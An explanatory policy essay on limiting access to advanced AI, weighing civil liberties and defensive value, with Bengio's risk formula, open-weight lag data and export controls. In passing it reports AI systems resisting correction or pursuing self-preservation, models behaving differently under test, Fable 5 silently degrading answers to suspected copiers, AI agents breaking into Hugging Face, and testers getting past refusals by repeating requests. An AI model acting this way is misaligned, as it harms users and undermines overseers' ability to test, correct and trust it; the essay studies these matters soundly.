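# Limiting Access to Advanced AI: Civil Liberties and the Defensive Value of Many Safe Systems

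## What is being weighed when access to advanced AI is limited?

An access limit is any rule or practice that keeps some people from using, copying or modifying an AI system. Companies and governments now apply such limits to many frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They do so because a model that helps a programmer find a flaw in her own software can help a thief find the same flaw in someone else's. But the limits also restrict what people may do with a widely useful technology, and they may leave the people who protect computer networks or public health without tools they need.

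Question 7 of the 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, presents two costs of limiting access to superhuman AI. It is written from the viewpoint of an objector who thinks the worry about AI is overdone. The objector says that limiting access would reduce people's freedoms. It could also weaken the fight against a rogue AI, an AI system that pursues harmful goals outside human control, because a diversity of safe AIs would help in that fight. The objector expects most AI systems to be safe, since accidents and ill-meaning people are exceptions.

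Bengio accepts that limiting access involves trade-offs, and that a large and diverse set of safe AIs "of comparable intelligence" should help people counter a rogue one. But societies already restrict access to nuclear technology, guns and planes, and he would do the same for superhuman AI systems (those that outperform humans on a vast array of tasks) "that are not demonstrably safe". He mainly fears that one algorithmic improvement could suddenly make a single system far more intelligent than all the others. He adds the conditions that a broad and representative group should govern superhuman AI and that everyone should share in the profits.

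The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the system. Even a harmless system stays restricted until someone shows that it is harmless, which has become harder to do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that Bengio chairs, found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. The limits in force in late 2026 mostly apply to particular abilities in computer security and biology. They do not follow Bengio's criterion, as no company first checks whether its model outperforms humans in all areas.

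Safety also depends on how people access a system. A model that refuses to write attack code while running on its developer's computers may write it after someone else has retrained it.

### The forms access takes

The usual starting point is Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which draws on five years of releases to describe six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Along the whole gradient, there is a tension between sharing power through openness and containing risk through closedness. For a discussion of limits, it is useful to know what the provider can still do at each level after people have started to use the model, and five forms of access are enough to show this.

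| Form of access | Whom the provider can refuse | Whom it can monitor | Whether it can take the release back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Nobody, once the weights are out | Nobody who runs a private copy | No |
| Public hosted use | People whose accounts it closes, and places it does not serve | Every user, if it keeps records | Yes, for future use |
| Hosted use with refusals | As above, and anyone who asks for a blocked kind of help | Every user, if it keeps records | Yes, and it can tighten or loosen the block at any time |
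| Vetted access | Everyone who has not passed its check | Every approved user, under a known identity | Yes, customer by customer |
| Internal use only | Everyone outside the company | Its own staff | There is no release to take back, unless the weights leak |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model without its maker. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a current open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which published the weights on 4 November 2026. Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) calculated that the model then matched a score on a general index of ability that a public proprietary model had first reached 64 days earlier. The gap was 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December.

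The "nobody" in the table's first row needs some qualification. Bengio and colleagues note that the sites that host downloads can take a model down, which stops many casual users, though anyone who saved a copy can pass it on. A licence can forbid certain uses, but enforcing it is harder. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that their licence prohibited. Hardware also limits use because, as Solaiman pointed out, the largest models are too big for ordinary personal computers, so a would-be user needs money or a rented data centre. Anyone who overcomes that limit can remove the safeguards by further training. A developer who later finds a dangerous flaw can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it.

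With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights and users send requests to the provider's computers. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released on 12 November 2026, is a hosted model that is open to the public and has a free tier, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Google can slow a user down or close an account. But providers often don't know who is behind an account, so a person they have removed may come back under another name.

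Companies that host their models can monitor how people use them, but they don't all monitor to the same extent, so two models with the same form of access can give users very different amounts of privacy. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and responses from its strongest models for 30 days, to help it spot new kinds of cyberattack. Business customers objected. In November, as Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company offered to let them store the records themselves and hold the encryption keys. Software still scans the records for signs of an attack and alerts Anthropic, but the company cannot read the text. OpenAI, its main rival, lets eligible customers leave no record, and is testing a method that would hide prompts from the company even while its model processes them.

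Nearly every hosted model declines some requests, so public hosted use and hosted use with refusals differ only in degree. The distinction is useful when a provider blocks most of a field of work for the general public. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the company's generally available models "block most cyber work". Claude Fable 5.2, its public flagship since 9 November, continues the practice, though the company reports about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than with its predecessor. These refusals depend only on the request, so a thief and a hospital's network administrator who type the same question get the same answer. Either may get around a refusal with cleverer wording, since attackers can exploit a model even when they can only send it queries.

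Under vetted access, what a user can do with a model depends on who they are. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says that vetted organisations get it through the company's verification programmes. OpenAI does much the same with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws. Approved customers can still lend their passwords or share their screens, a weakness Solaiman saw in every gated release. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that requests to GPT-6 Cyber must by default come from approved networks, and this weakness may be one reason. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls such arrangements "structured access", a term it takes from earlier work by Shevlane. The developer offers a capability through an interface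 it controls, so that it can enforce rules, watch for abuse and revoke access.

The most restricted models are those that only their makers use. Mediafax's *AI-ul Anthropic a descoperit o metodă de atac asupra criptării viitorului* reproduces a statement of 30 November 2026 in which Anthropic published theoretical results on encryption that it had obtained with "unreleased Claude models". More such models may follow, because *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the company also says it has paused the general release of new frontier models.

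A provider controls a closed model only as long as it keeps the weights secure. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its maker opened a hosted version. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, but they cite research that casts doubt on whether AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

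Developers can withdraw a hosted model after release, and this has already happened. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of unveiling them to comply with a US directive against their use by foreign nationals, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. No one could have switched off Kimi K3.1 Pro. Withdrawing a model only ends further use, though, and people keep what they have already learned or built with it.

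### Misuse and rogue AI

Limits on access to advanced AI are meant to reduce two dangers, misuse and rogue AI, and they work differently on each. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. A rogue AI pursues a harmful goal itself, with nobody in control of it, whether or not anyone intended that. Bengio separates the two in a poll attached to his FAQ. One statement is about whether someone will intentionally instruct a superhuman AI to do something catastrophic, and another is about whether someone will instruct it in ways that leave it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself. The *International AI Safety Report* makes a similar distinction, covering malicious use in one chapter and loss of control in another, under malfunctions.

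A single event can involve both misuse and a rogue AI. Bengio mentions Chaos-GPT, a program that somebody set up in 2023 as a joke and instructed to destroy humanity. Giving that instruction was misuse, and if the program had been competent enough to keep going after its owner tried to stop it, it would also have been a rogue AI.

Limiting access reduces misuse by sorting people. If a provider can tell a criminal from a security engineer, it can turn away the criminal and serve the engineer, and society loses little. Sorting by intention does much less against a rogue AI, because a person with an honest purpose and a clean record can also give a system a goal that turns out badly. To reduce this risk, a limit has to leave fewer occasions for things to go wrong and restrict the riskiest systems to people who follow strict procedures. Bengio wants committees, not individuals, to decide what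 to ask such a system in its first tests.

The "internal use only" option in the table above is the tightest limit against outside attackers, but it offers no comparable protection against a system that goes wrong on its maker's own computers. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, seems to accept this, since according to Mathur he now proposes risk assessments that include internal use.

### Attackers, liberties and defence

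Limiting access has the benefit of leaving fewer attackers and fewer people whose systems might accidentally go rogue. Bengio includes a rough formula for the risk with his poll, and estimates that a thousandfold cut in access would reduce the danger by almost as much. The actual benefit depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues call the harm that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible "marginal risk", and they warn that a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

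On the other side are, first, the liberties of everyone who would have used the system lawfully. Limits affect what these people can do and say with it, and also their privacy, because providers that vet customers ask who they are, and providers that monitor customers keep or scan what they write. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supports the case for these liberties with the examples of a Māori broadcaster that builds its own speech models and East African farmers whose phones diagnose diseased cassava leaves where there is no signal. "None of them asked permission," the organisation's technology chief writes. The examples show why independence from a provider is worth having, but they are weaker evidence about what people lose when a company withholds a frontier model, because Mozilla campaigns for openness and the model on the farmers' phones is tiny compared with the systems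 that today's limits cover.

Another consideration is defensive capacity, people's ability to detect, stop or repair what attackers and rogue systems do. Anthropic concedes, in the same announcement that defends its blocks, that defenders need the most powerful tools to secure their systems. After Fable 5 became unavailable in June, a broad group of security experts criticised the government's action. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Alex Stamos of Stanford University as saying that almost nobody in his industry believed the action had a factual basis.

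Bengio's objector combines liberty and defence in a single objection, as do most opponents of a given limit. But a limit can harm one without harming the other. Two weeks after the June shutdown, the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. If those were the defenders who mattered most, the country regained much of the defence it had lost. Everyone else was still denied access, so their liberty remained as restricted as before.

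A block on cyber work in an otherwise public model has roughly the opposite effect. Users do not have to show a passport, and they can write, argue and study much as they please. But a volunteer who maintains widely used free software, and who does not belong to an organisation that would pass a check, cannot use the model to attack her own code and find its weaknesses. The block restricts most people only slightly, but it may seriously weaken the security of everyone who runs her software.

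The two objections also call for different evidence. The objection about defence, like the case for limits, depends on how much harm a limit prevents. If a limit keeps advanced AI from more defenders than attackers, it fails by that standard, and even someone who cared nothing for liberty should drop it. The objection about liberty still applies when a limit reduces harm overall. A rule could make everybody a little safer and still demand too much of them, or place the burden on the wrong people, as critics may say of a rule that sorts users by nationality.

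A remedy for one objection may not help with the other. Giving strong tools to selected defenders partly restores defence, but it leaves a company to judge who counts as a defender. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes that role as a new centre of power in the field. Defence is only partly restored because the objector in question 7 was counting on a diversity of safe AIs, and a hundred vetted firms that all rent the same model from the same provider do not supply that.

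## How much does limiting access reduce the danger?

The thousandfold figure comes from the poll in the FAQ, in which Bengio asks experts to put a probability on each of four statements. Every statement assumes no relevant change in society's structure or regulations.

- PA is the probability that, within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
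- PB is the probability, given A, that someone on Earth will intentionally tell such a system to do something whose success would be catastrophic.
- PC is the probability, given A, that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- PD is the probability that existing defences will prevent a catastrophe, given A and at least one of B and C.

The approximate risk of catastrophe is then:

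PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The product (1 − PB) × (1 − PC) is the chance that nobody gives either kind of instruction, so one minus that product is the chance that somebody does. For simplicity, this treats B and C as independent once A is true. The last factor is the chance that the defences fail. With invented values of 0.5 for PA, 0.3 for both PB and PC, and 0.8 for PD, the middle factor is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.2, or about 5%.

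Since nobody knows the true values, Bengio recommends calculating the whole product from each person's answers, then averaging the results. The order matters. Suppose one expert answers 0.9 for PA and 0.5 for PD, another answers 0.1 and 0.99, and both put the middle factor at 0.51. Their risk estimates are about 23% and 0.05%, which average 11.5%. Averaging their answers before multiplying gives only 6.5%, because it ignores that the expert who considers such systems more likely also has less faith in the defences.

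Limiting access mainly affects PB and PC, because fewer people could give a disastrous instruction. It can also lower PD if it takes tools away from defenders. In the first example, a fall in PD from 0.8 to 0.6 doubles the risk to about 10%, and the limit would have to halve the middle factor just to offset that. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate subcommittee that governments can influence three factors besides access that also matter: whether systems act as intended, how capable they are, and how much they can do in the world.

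Statement A poses a problem for relying on limits. If a midsize company can afford to build a superhuman system, a provider achieves little by turning customers away, because they can build their own or buy from someone less careful. Limits would then have to cover everyone able to build such a system, as well as everyone who wants to use one.

### Fewer users

Whether a thousandfold cut in access produces an almost thousandfold cut in risk depends on how dangerous each user is. If N people have access, and each independently causes a disaster with probability p, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^N, so the risk of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

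| Chance that one user causes a disaster | Risk with 1,000,000 users | Risk with 1,000 users | Risk falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 63% | 0.1% | 630 |
| One in ten thousand | Near certainty | 9.5% | 10 |
| One in a hundred | Near certainty | Near certainty | 1 |

Bengio's remark is right only for the first two rows. The effect of a limit depends on N times p, the expected number of disasters. When this is well below one, risk is nearly proportional to the number of users. When it is far above one, a limit can remove most users and still leave enough to make a disaster likely. A limit works well with the invented values from the formula. If the 51% chance that somebody gives a disastrous instruction comes from many users with equal small chances, cutting their number a thousandfold reduces it to about 0.07%, and the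 overall risk drops from 5% to 0.007%.

The table shows the chance of at least one disaster, which is the right measure for something humanity might not survive. For harms that people survive and can count, such as break-ins to company networks, the expected number is more relevant, and it falls a thousandfold in every row.

But the calculation assumes that all users are equally dangerous. If only ten of a million users would attempt a catastrophic attack, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, the risk that at least one succeeds is 65%. A lottery that admitted 1,000 of the million would probably admit none of the ten. But if two of them got in with stolen passwords, the risk would be 19%, so excluding 99.9% of users would have reduced it by a factor of little more than three. This is a realistic worry because the people best able to get around a check are skilled and well funded, and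 their attacks would do the most damage. A good check could also do better than a lottery by identifying the attackers and letting almost everyone else in.

The assumption of independence is doubtful for rogue AI in particular. If ordinary instructions can bring out a flaw in a system, a thousand careful users may be about as likely to run into it as a million careless ones.

### The break-even point

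If safe AI systems help people stop attacks, limiting access to those systems also makes each remaining attack more likely to succeed. A limit that divides the number of attempts by r does net harm if it multiplies the success rate by more than r.

For example, suppose limiting access cuts attempts from 100 to 20, so r is 5. If 10% of attacks succeeded before and 30% succeed afterwards, the number of successful attacks falls from 10 to 6, and the limit has helped. The break-even point is a success rate of 50%, which keeps the number at 10. At 60%, it rises to 12.

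A success rate can't exceed 100%, so if a quarter of attacks already succeed, a limit with an r of 5 can't increase the number of successes, however badly it weakens the defence. Where 100 attacks once produced 25 successes, attackers now make only 20 attempts. The objection about defence is therefore most serious where defenders currently stop nearly everything. If a defence that blocked 99% of attacks now blocks 94%, the share that gets through rises sixfold, which more than cancels a fivefold cut in attempts.

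Some successful attacks do more damage than others, though. If a limit mostly discourages amateurs, the remaining attacks will be larger on average, and their greater success could raise the total damage even as fewer attacks succeed overall.

Nobody seems to have measured r, or the change in success rates, for a real limit, so people argue from cases. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since Hugging Face is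 an AI company whose staff can use such a model at short notice, and most hospitals have no such staff.

### The lag of open-weight models

All these calculations assume that the limit keeps excluding people. It stops doing so once they can get an equally capable model elsewhere, most obviously an open-weight one.

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones on an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and counted back to the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. An earlier analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, had found a lag of three months.

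This method favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of the statistical resamplings. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The real gap may be wider still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them for the public ones, and the leading developers of closed models don't always release their best models.

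An average over many abilities is only a rough guide to the abilities that current limits cover. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skill separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell from a stalled attack whether the model lacked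 hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, unlike a well-protected company's network.

In AISI's tests, safeguards and price did little to limit the number of attacks someone could attempt with the open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past that by repeating the request a few times. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weaker attacker, but a criminal could run it about seventy times for the price of one run with Opus.

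American government testers report somewhat longer lags. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May and found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to a model about six months older. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software but trailed the American leaders by a wide margin, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. These tests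 differ too much to show that the gap has widened since July.

Some skills spread faster than others. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. If the company's figures are accurate, an open model caught up with a restricted one in finding flaws within about two months, but limiting access to Mythos 5 still kept the public from using its considerably greater ability to exploit them.

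Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. The Chinese government, which proposed new export controls in October 2026, could cause a longer interruption. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, takes the proposal to mean that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models now but wants others to know that it could. The lag therefore depends partly on Chinese policy, which American and British regulators don't control.

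### Leaks and copies

Attackers don't need to wait for an open model if they can get into a restricted one. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* describes two developments that reportedly led the White House to intervene in June 2026. Unauthorised parties had gained access to restricted models, and users could in limited cases bypass the safeguards of public ones. If the report is correct, limiting access to vetted users doesn't keep everyone else out. In the user-count calculation, though, who the intruders were matters more than how many there were, as the example of the ten attackers shows.

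Distillation is a more gradual way around a limit. A developer sends a stronger model many prompts and trains a smaller model on the answers to reproduce the stronger one's behaviour. This requires only ordinary access, not stolen weights, so a provider that serves the public is always exposed to it to some extent. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites fear of distillation as one reason leading American companies don't publish even their older models. The same companies are asking Congress for an exemption from antitrust law so they can work together against theft and distillation by Chinese competitors.

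Countermeasures against copying can hurt honest customers. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Anthropic apologised in June 2026 after it emerged that Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users the company suspected of trying to copy the model. A user wrongly suspected would have received worse answers without knowing why.

It is hard to tell how much distillation has shortened the lag. The companies that complain about it have a commercial interest in the answer, and Tech Policy Press still calls it "alleged" when discussing American officials' suggestions that they might restrict Chinese open models in retaliation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind in cyberattacks. This would make sense, since a copy can learn only from what the original answers, and the public versions of the strongest models refuse most cyber work. If so,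 besides denying users a skill, those refusals slow its spread to other models.

### What export controls can reach

Governments have tried to extend the lag with export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it supplies certain goods or technology abroad. These controls can take effect within days for a hosted model, as the US order of June 2026 did. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work for open-weight models only at the right chokepoints. A control on publication would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access. According to Just Security, such a control would also do little about misuse at home.

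The scarcest physical ingredient is the advanced chips used to train models. The United States restricted their sale to China years ago, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes a gap in the restrictions. An October 2023 rule barred exports of the chips to other countries for entities headquartered in China, but it did not expressly cover entities that rented time on chips in someone else's data centre. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, and the region's chip imports soared.

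On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule can also apply to chips a data centre already has, if the operator starts using them for such customers. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences too, with some exceptions, because the department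 sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's stated aim, which is to make it harder for companies from these countries to train advanced models on American chips. If it works, future Chinese models may arrive later or be weaker. It is too early to see an effect, and China is building its own chip industry. The rule doesn't affect models people have already downloaded, and running one takes far fewer than 750 chips.

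The rule also removes an earlier control on exporting the weights of advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out. The government never enforced that control, which exempted published weights anyway, so removing it has a limited effect. The new restrictions on chips don't keep American companies from publishing weights either. Amazon released Ergo's weights twelve days after the rule took effect.

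### The dispute over non-proliferation

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against what they call non-proliferation, or policies that try to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. One of their objections is that such policies are hard to enforce. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of capability, and rich organisations and states can pay even when the cost is high. Keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands would therefore take an extraordinary degree of international cooperation, and criminals would ignore a licensing rule.

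Narayanan and Kapoor also consider non-proliferation brittle. If people's safety depends on nobody dangerous getting hold of a model, one leak or one new developer can undo it, and a society that has relied on limiting access will not have prepared anything else. They would instead put the effort into resilience, strengthening defences at the points where an attack does its damage, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before criminals use them.

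The evidence on enforcement mostly favours the critics of access limits. The lag is a matter of months, and the gap in the chip controls stayed open for three years. Bengio's comparison with nuclear technology is weakest on enforcement because, as he observes, bomb material is hard to get while anyone can download software. A related criticism, published in Lawfare, is that it is a fallacy to think denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead. That criticism concerns national advantage, however, and a limit that fails to preserve an American lead could still keep a dangerous tool from criminals for a while.

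Supporters of limits can reply that even a temporary delay is worth having. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can act before everyone has the same capabilities without the safeguards. Suppose a new model can find flaws that defenders need six months to repair. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers have up to six months to exploit them. If attackers get it four months later than defenders, they have at most two months, and if they get it seven months later, they have none. Bengio concedes that reducing access would slow things down but thinks this "may be a good thing", because people and institutions can adapt to AI if its abilities grow slowly enough.

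In his formula, a delay of this kind does little to change PB or PC. These concern what someone on Earth will do with the technology once it exists, and just as many people will be able to do it once a six-month limit ends. The delay's lasting benefit has to come through PD, from the defences people build during it. To that extent, the reply rests on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that resilience is what protects people in the end, and adds that resilience takes time to build.

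A delay helps only if defenders can use it. According to an article in Homeland Security News Wire, the original American plan was to give companies and government agencies the strongest models early, so they could repair as many flaws as possible before adversaries had anything similar. The article criticizes the restrictions of June 2026 because they risked wasting this period by taking the tools from the people who were supposed to make the repairs. Six months will not be enough for everyone. A software company can send out a fix in days, but a factory that runs machines whose manufacturer no longer exists may be unable to repair them.

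## Why might many safe AI systems protect people from malicious ones?

The kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor want takes a great deal of work, such as finding flaws, watching networks and repairing damage, and AI systems could do much of it. The defensive argument is that many safe AI systems, run by many different operators, can detect, stop or repair the harm malicious ones do. A safe system here is one that reliably does what its legitimate operators intend and does not cause serious harm by itself.

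### Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral

Sam Altman and Elon Musk made this argument in December 2015, when they announced OpenAI as a non-profit that would make its work available to everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and that their collective force contains the bad ones. He expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk also thought many AIs were probably better than a few.

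For this argument to hold, good people must outnumber bad ones, and their AIs must together be strong enough to overpower Dr. Evil's. Altman also compared only the extremes, in which either everyone has the technology or one party does, and left out the arrangements in between, which companies now use.

Scott Alexander, who quotes the interview in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), thought it focused on the wrong threat. He imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Testing takes years, so Dr. Amoral would win any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his findings while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the untested system, so the most careless person decides when the AI is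 first used.

Alexander saw two ways a large population of friendly AIs could fail to help. One is a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes from being as smart as a cow on 1 January to far beyond any human by 1 February. People would have almost no time to use their own AIs between the first useful one and the first that nobody can control. The other is the control problem, in which the makers of a superhuman AI may be unable to get it to do what they mean, and it may resist correction. Levy and Altman discussed who would use such an AI, but giving people copies of one that nobody can control would not protect them.

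He accepted that many roughly equal systems will exist if AI advances slowly and people can control it, and that OpenAI's plan made the most sense in that case. Even then, he doubted the plan would achieve much, because governments already break up or regulate companies that become too powerful.

One reply to Alexander, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, disputes the hard takeoff. It argues that knowledge grows through interaction with the world, which limits its speed, and that an early human-level system would use so many resources that it would be hard to hide. If the public demanded transparency strongly enough, governments could find and stop Dr. Amoral's project, using AI that is good at detecting secret AI. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book Alexander had drawn on, was less sure. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017),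 he judged that more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term, but found the later effects complex. How one evaluates them may depend on whether one wants to benefit the present generation or gives future generations equal weight.

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever shared Alexander's worry. In a message reproduced on programmer Simon Willison's blog, he wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as AI came closer. OpenAI has since become less open and now mostly offers closed models.

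Eleven years later, progress looks more like Alexander's slow case than his fast one, because open-weight models have followed the best closed ones within months. His argument also concerned research findings, which would help Dr. Amoral build something stronger more than a finished model would, though he can still strip out a finished model's safeguards. But the fast case concerns what happens once AI systems can improve themselves, and we can't judge that from the record so far.

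### Zuckerberg's balance of power

While OpenAI became more closed, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for open models. In 2024 he wrote that open-source AI would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and let society deploy the technology "more evenly and safely" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). But on a podcast the same year, he said that openly releasing a model might not be safe if AI capabilities changed significantly.

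In *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Zuckerberg turned the case for openness into a theory of safety based on "balance of power". He argues that no single superintelligence (an AI beyond human capacity) could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict and it would have to favor some values over others. In his view, safety has to come instead from people and institutions with competing interests who check each other, as they do in a democracy.

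He offers two thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, if only one person had a superintelligence for computer security, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, all systems would become more secure.

The lawyer example is more convincing than the security one. A court has a judge and rules, and it hears both sides before anything happens. A burglar's AI has to find only one way in, and the building's owner may never have switched hers on. Zuckerberg therefore also needs the claim that widely available AI would "harden and update every system", which he says will be definitely true only once AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, he proposes that AI companies give the government intermediate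 checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) so that its engineers can repair critical systems early without delaying the public release. However, an unfinished model may miss some flaws that the finished one can find.

He also expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers, just as police forces and armies have more weapons than criminals. Defenders would then get more intelligence out of the same models, and in some cases they would have better models too. This is plausible for society as a whole, but less so for a single target, since a small hospital may have less computing power to spare than the gang attacking it.

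Zuckerberg wants each agent to share its owner's goals rather than its maker's, within legal and safety boundaries. A malicious owner's agent could then be malicious too, and other people's agents would have to stop it. He adds that people will not trust agents that act against them, so if billions of people use and scrutinise these agents, their makers will have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals. That inference is weak because people trust a product that has worked so far, and a flaw that appears only in rare situations could survive years of everyday use.

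Zuckerberg also describes how this balance could disappear. He supposes that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. A laboratory with 2% of the world's computing power would then have the equivalent of 200 units of computing power to everyone else's 98. He hopes that several laboratories would reach this point at about the same time, or that companies committed to individual empowerment would build enough computing power to keep up while using most of it for people's own goals. He concedes that it isn't clear whether a superintelligence can be counted on to be benevolent without people directing it.

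Zuckerberg has a business interest in the conclusion, because Meta's strategy is to give AI agents to billions of people. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that, along with the essay, Meta announced the open-weight model Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2.

### The July letter

On 24 July, Nvidia and Microsoft led a coalition of technology companies in an open letter that called on policymakers to promote open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) puts the number of companies behind the letter at 25. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both mostly sell closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, but not Anthropic.

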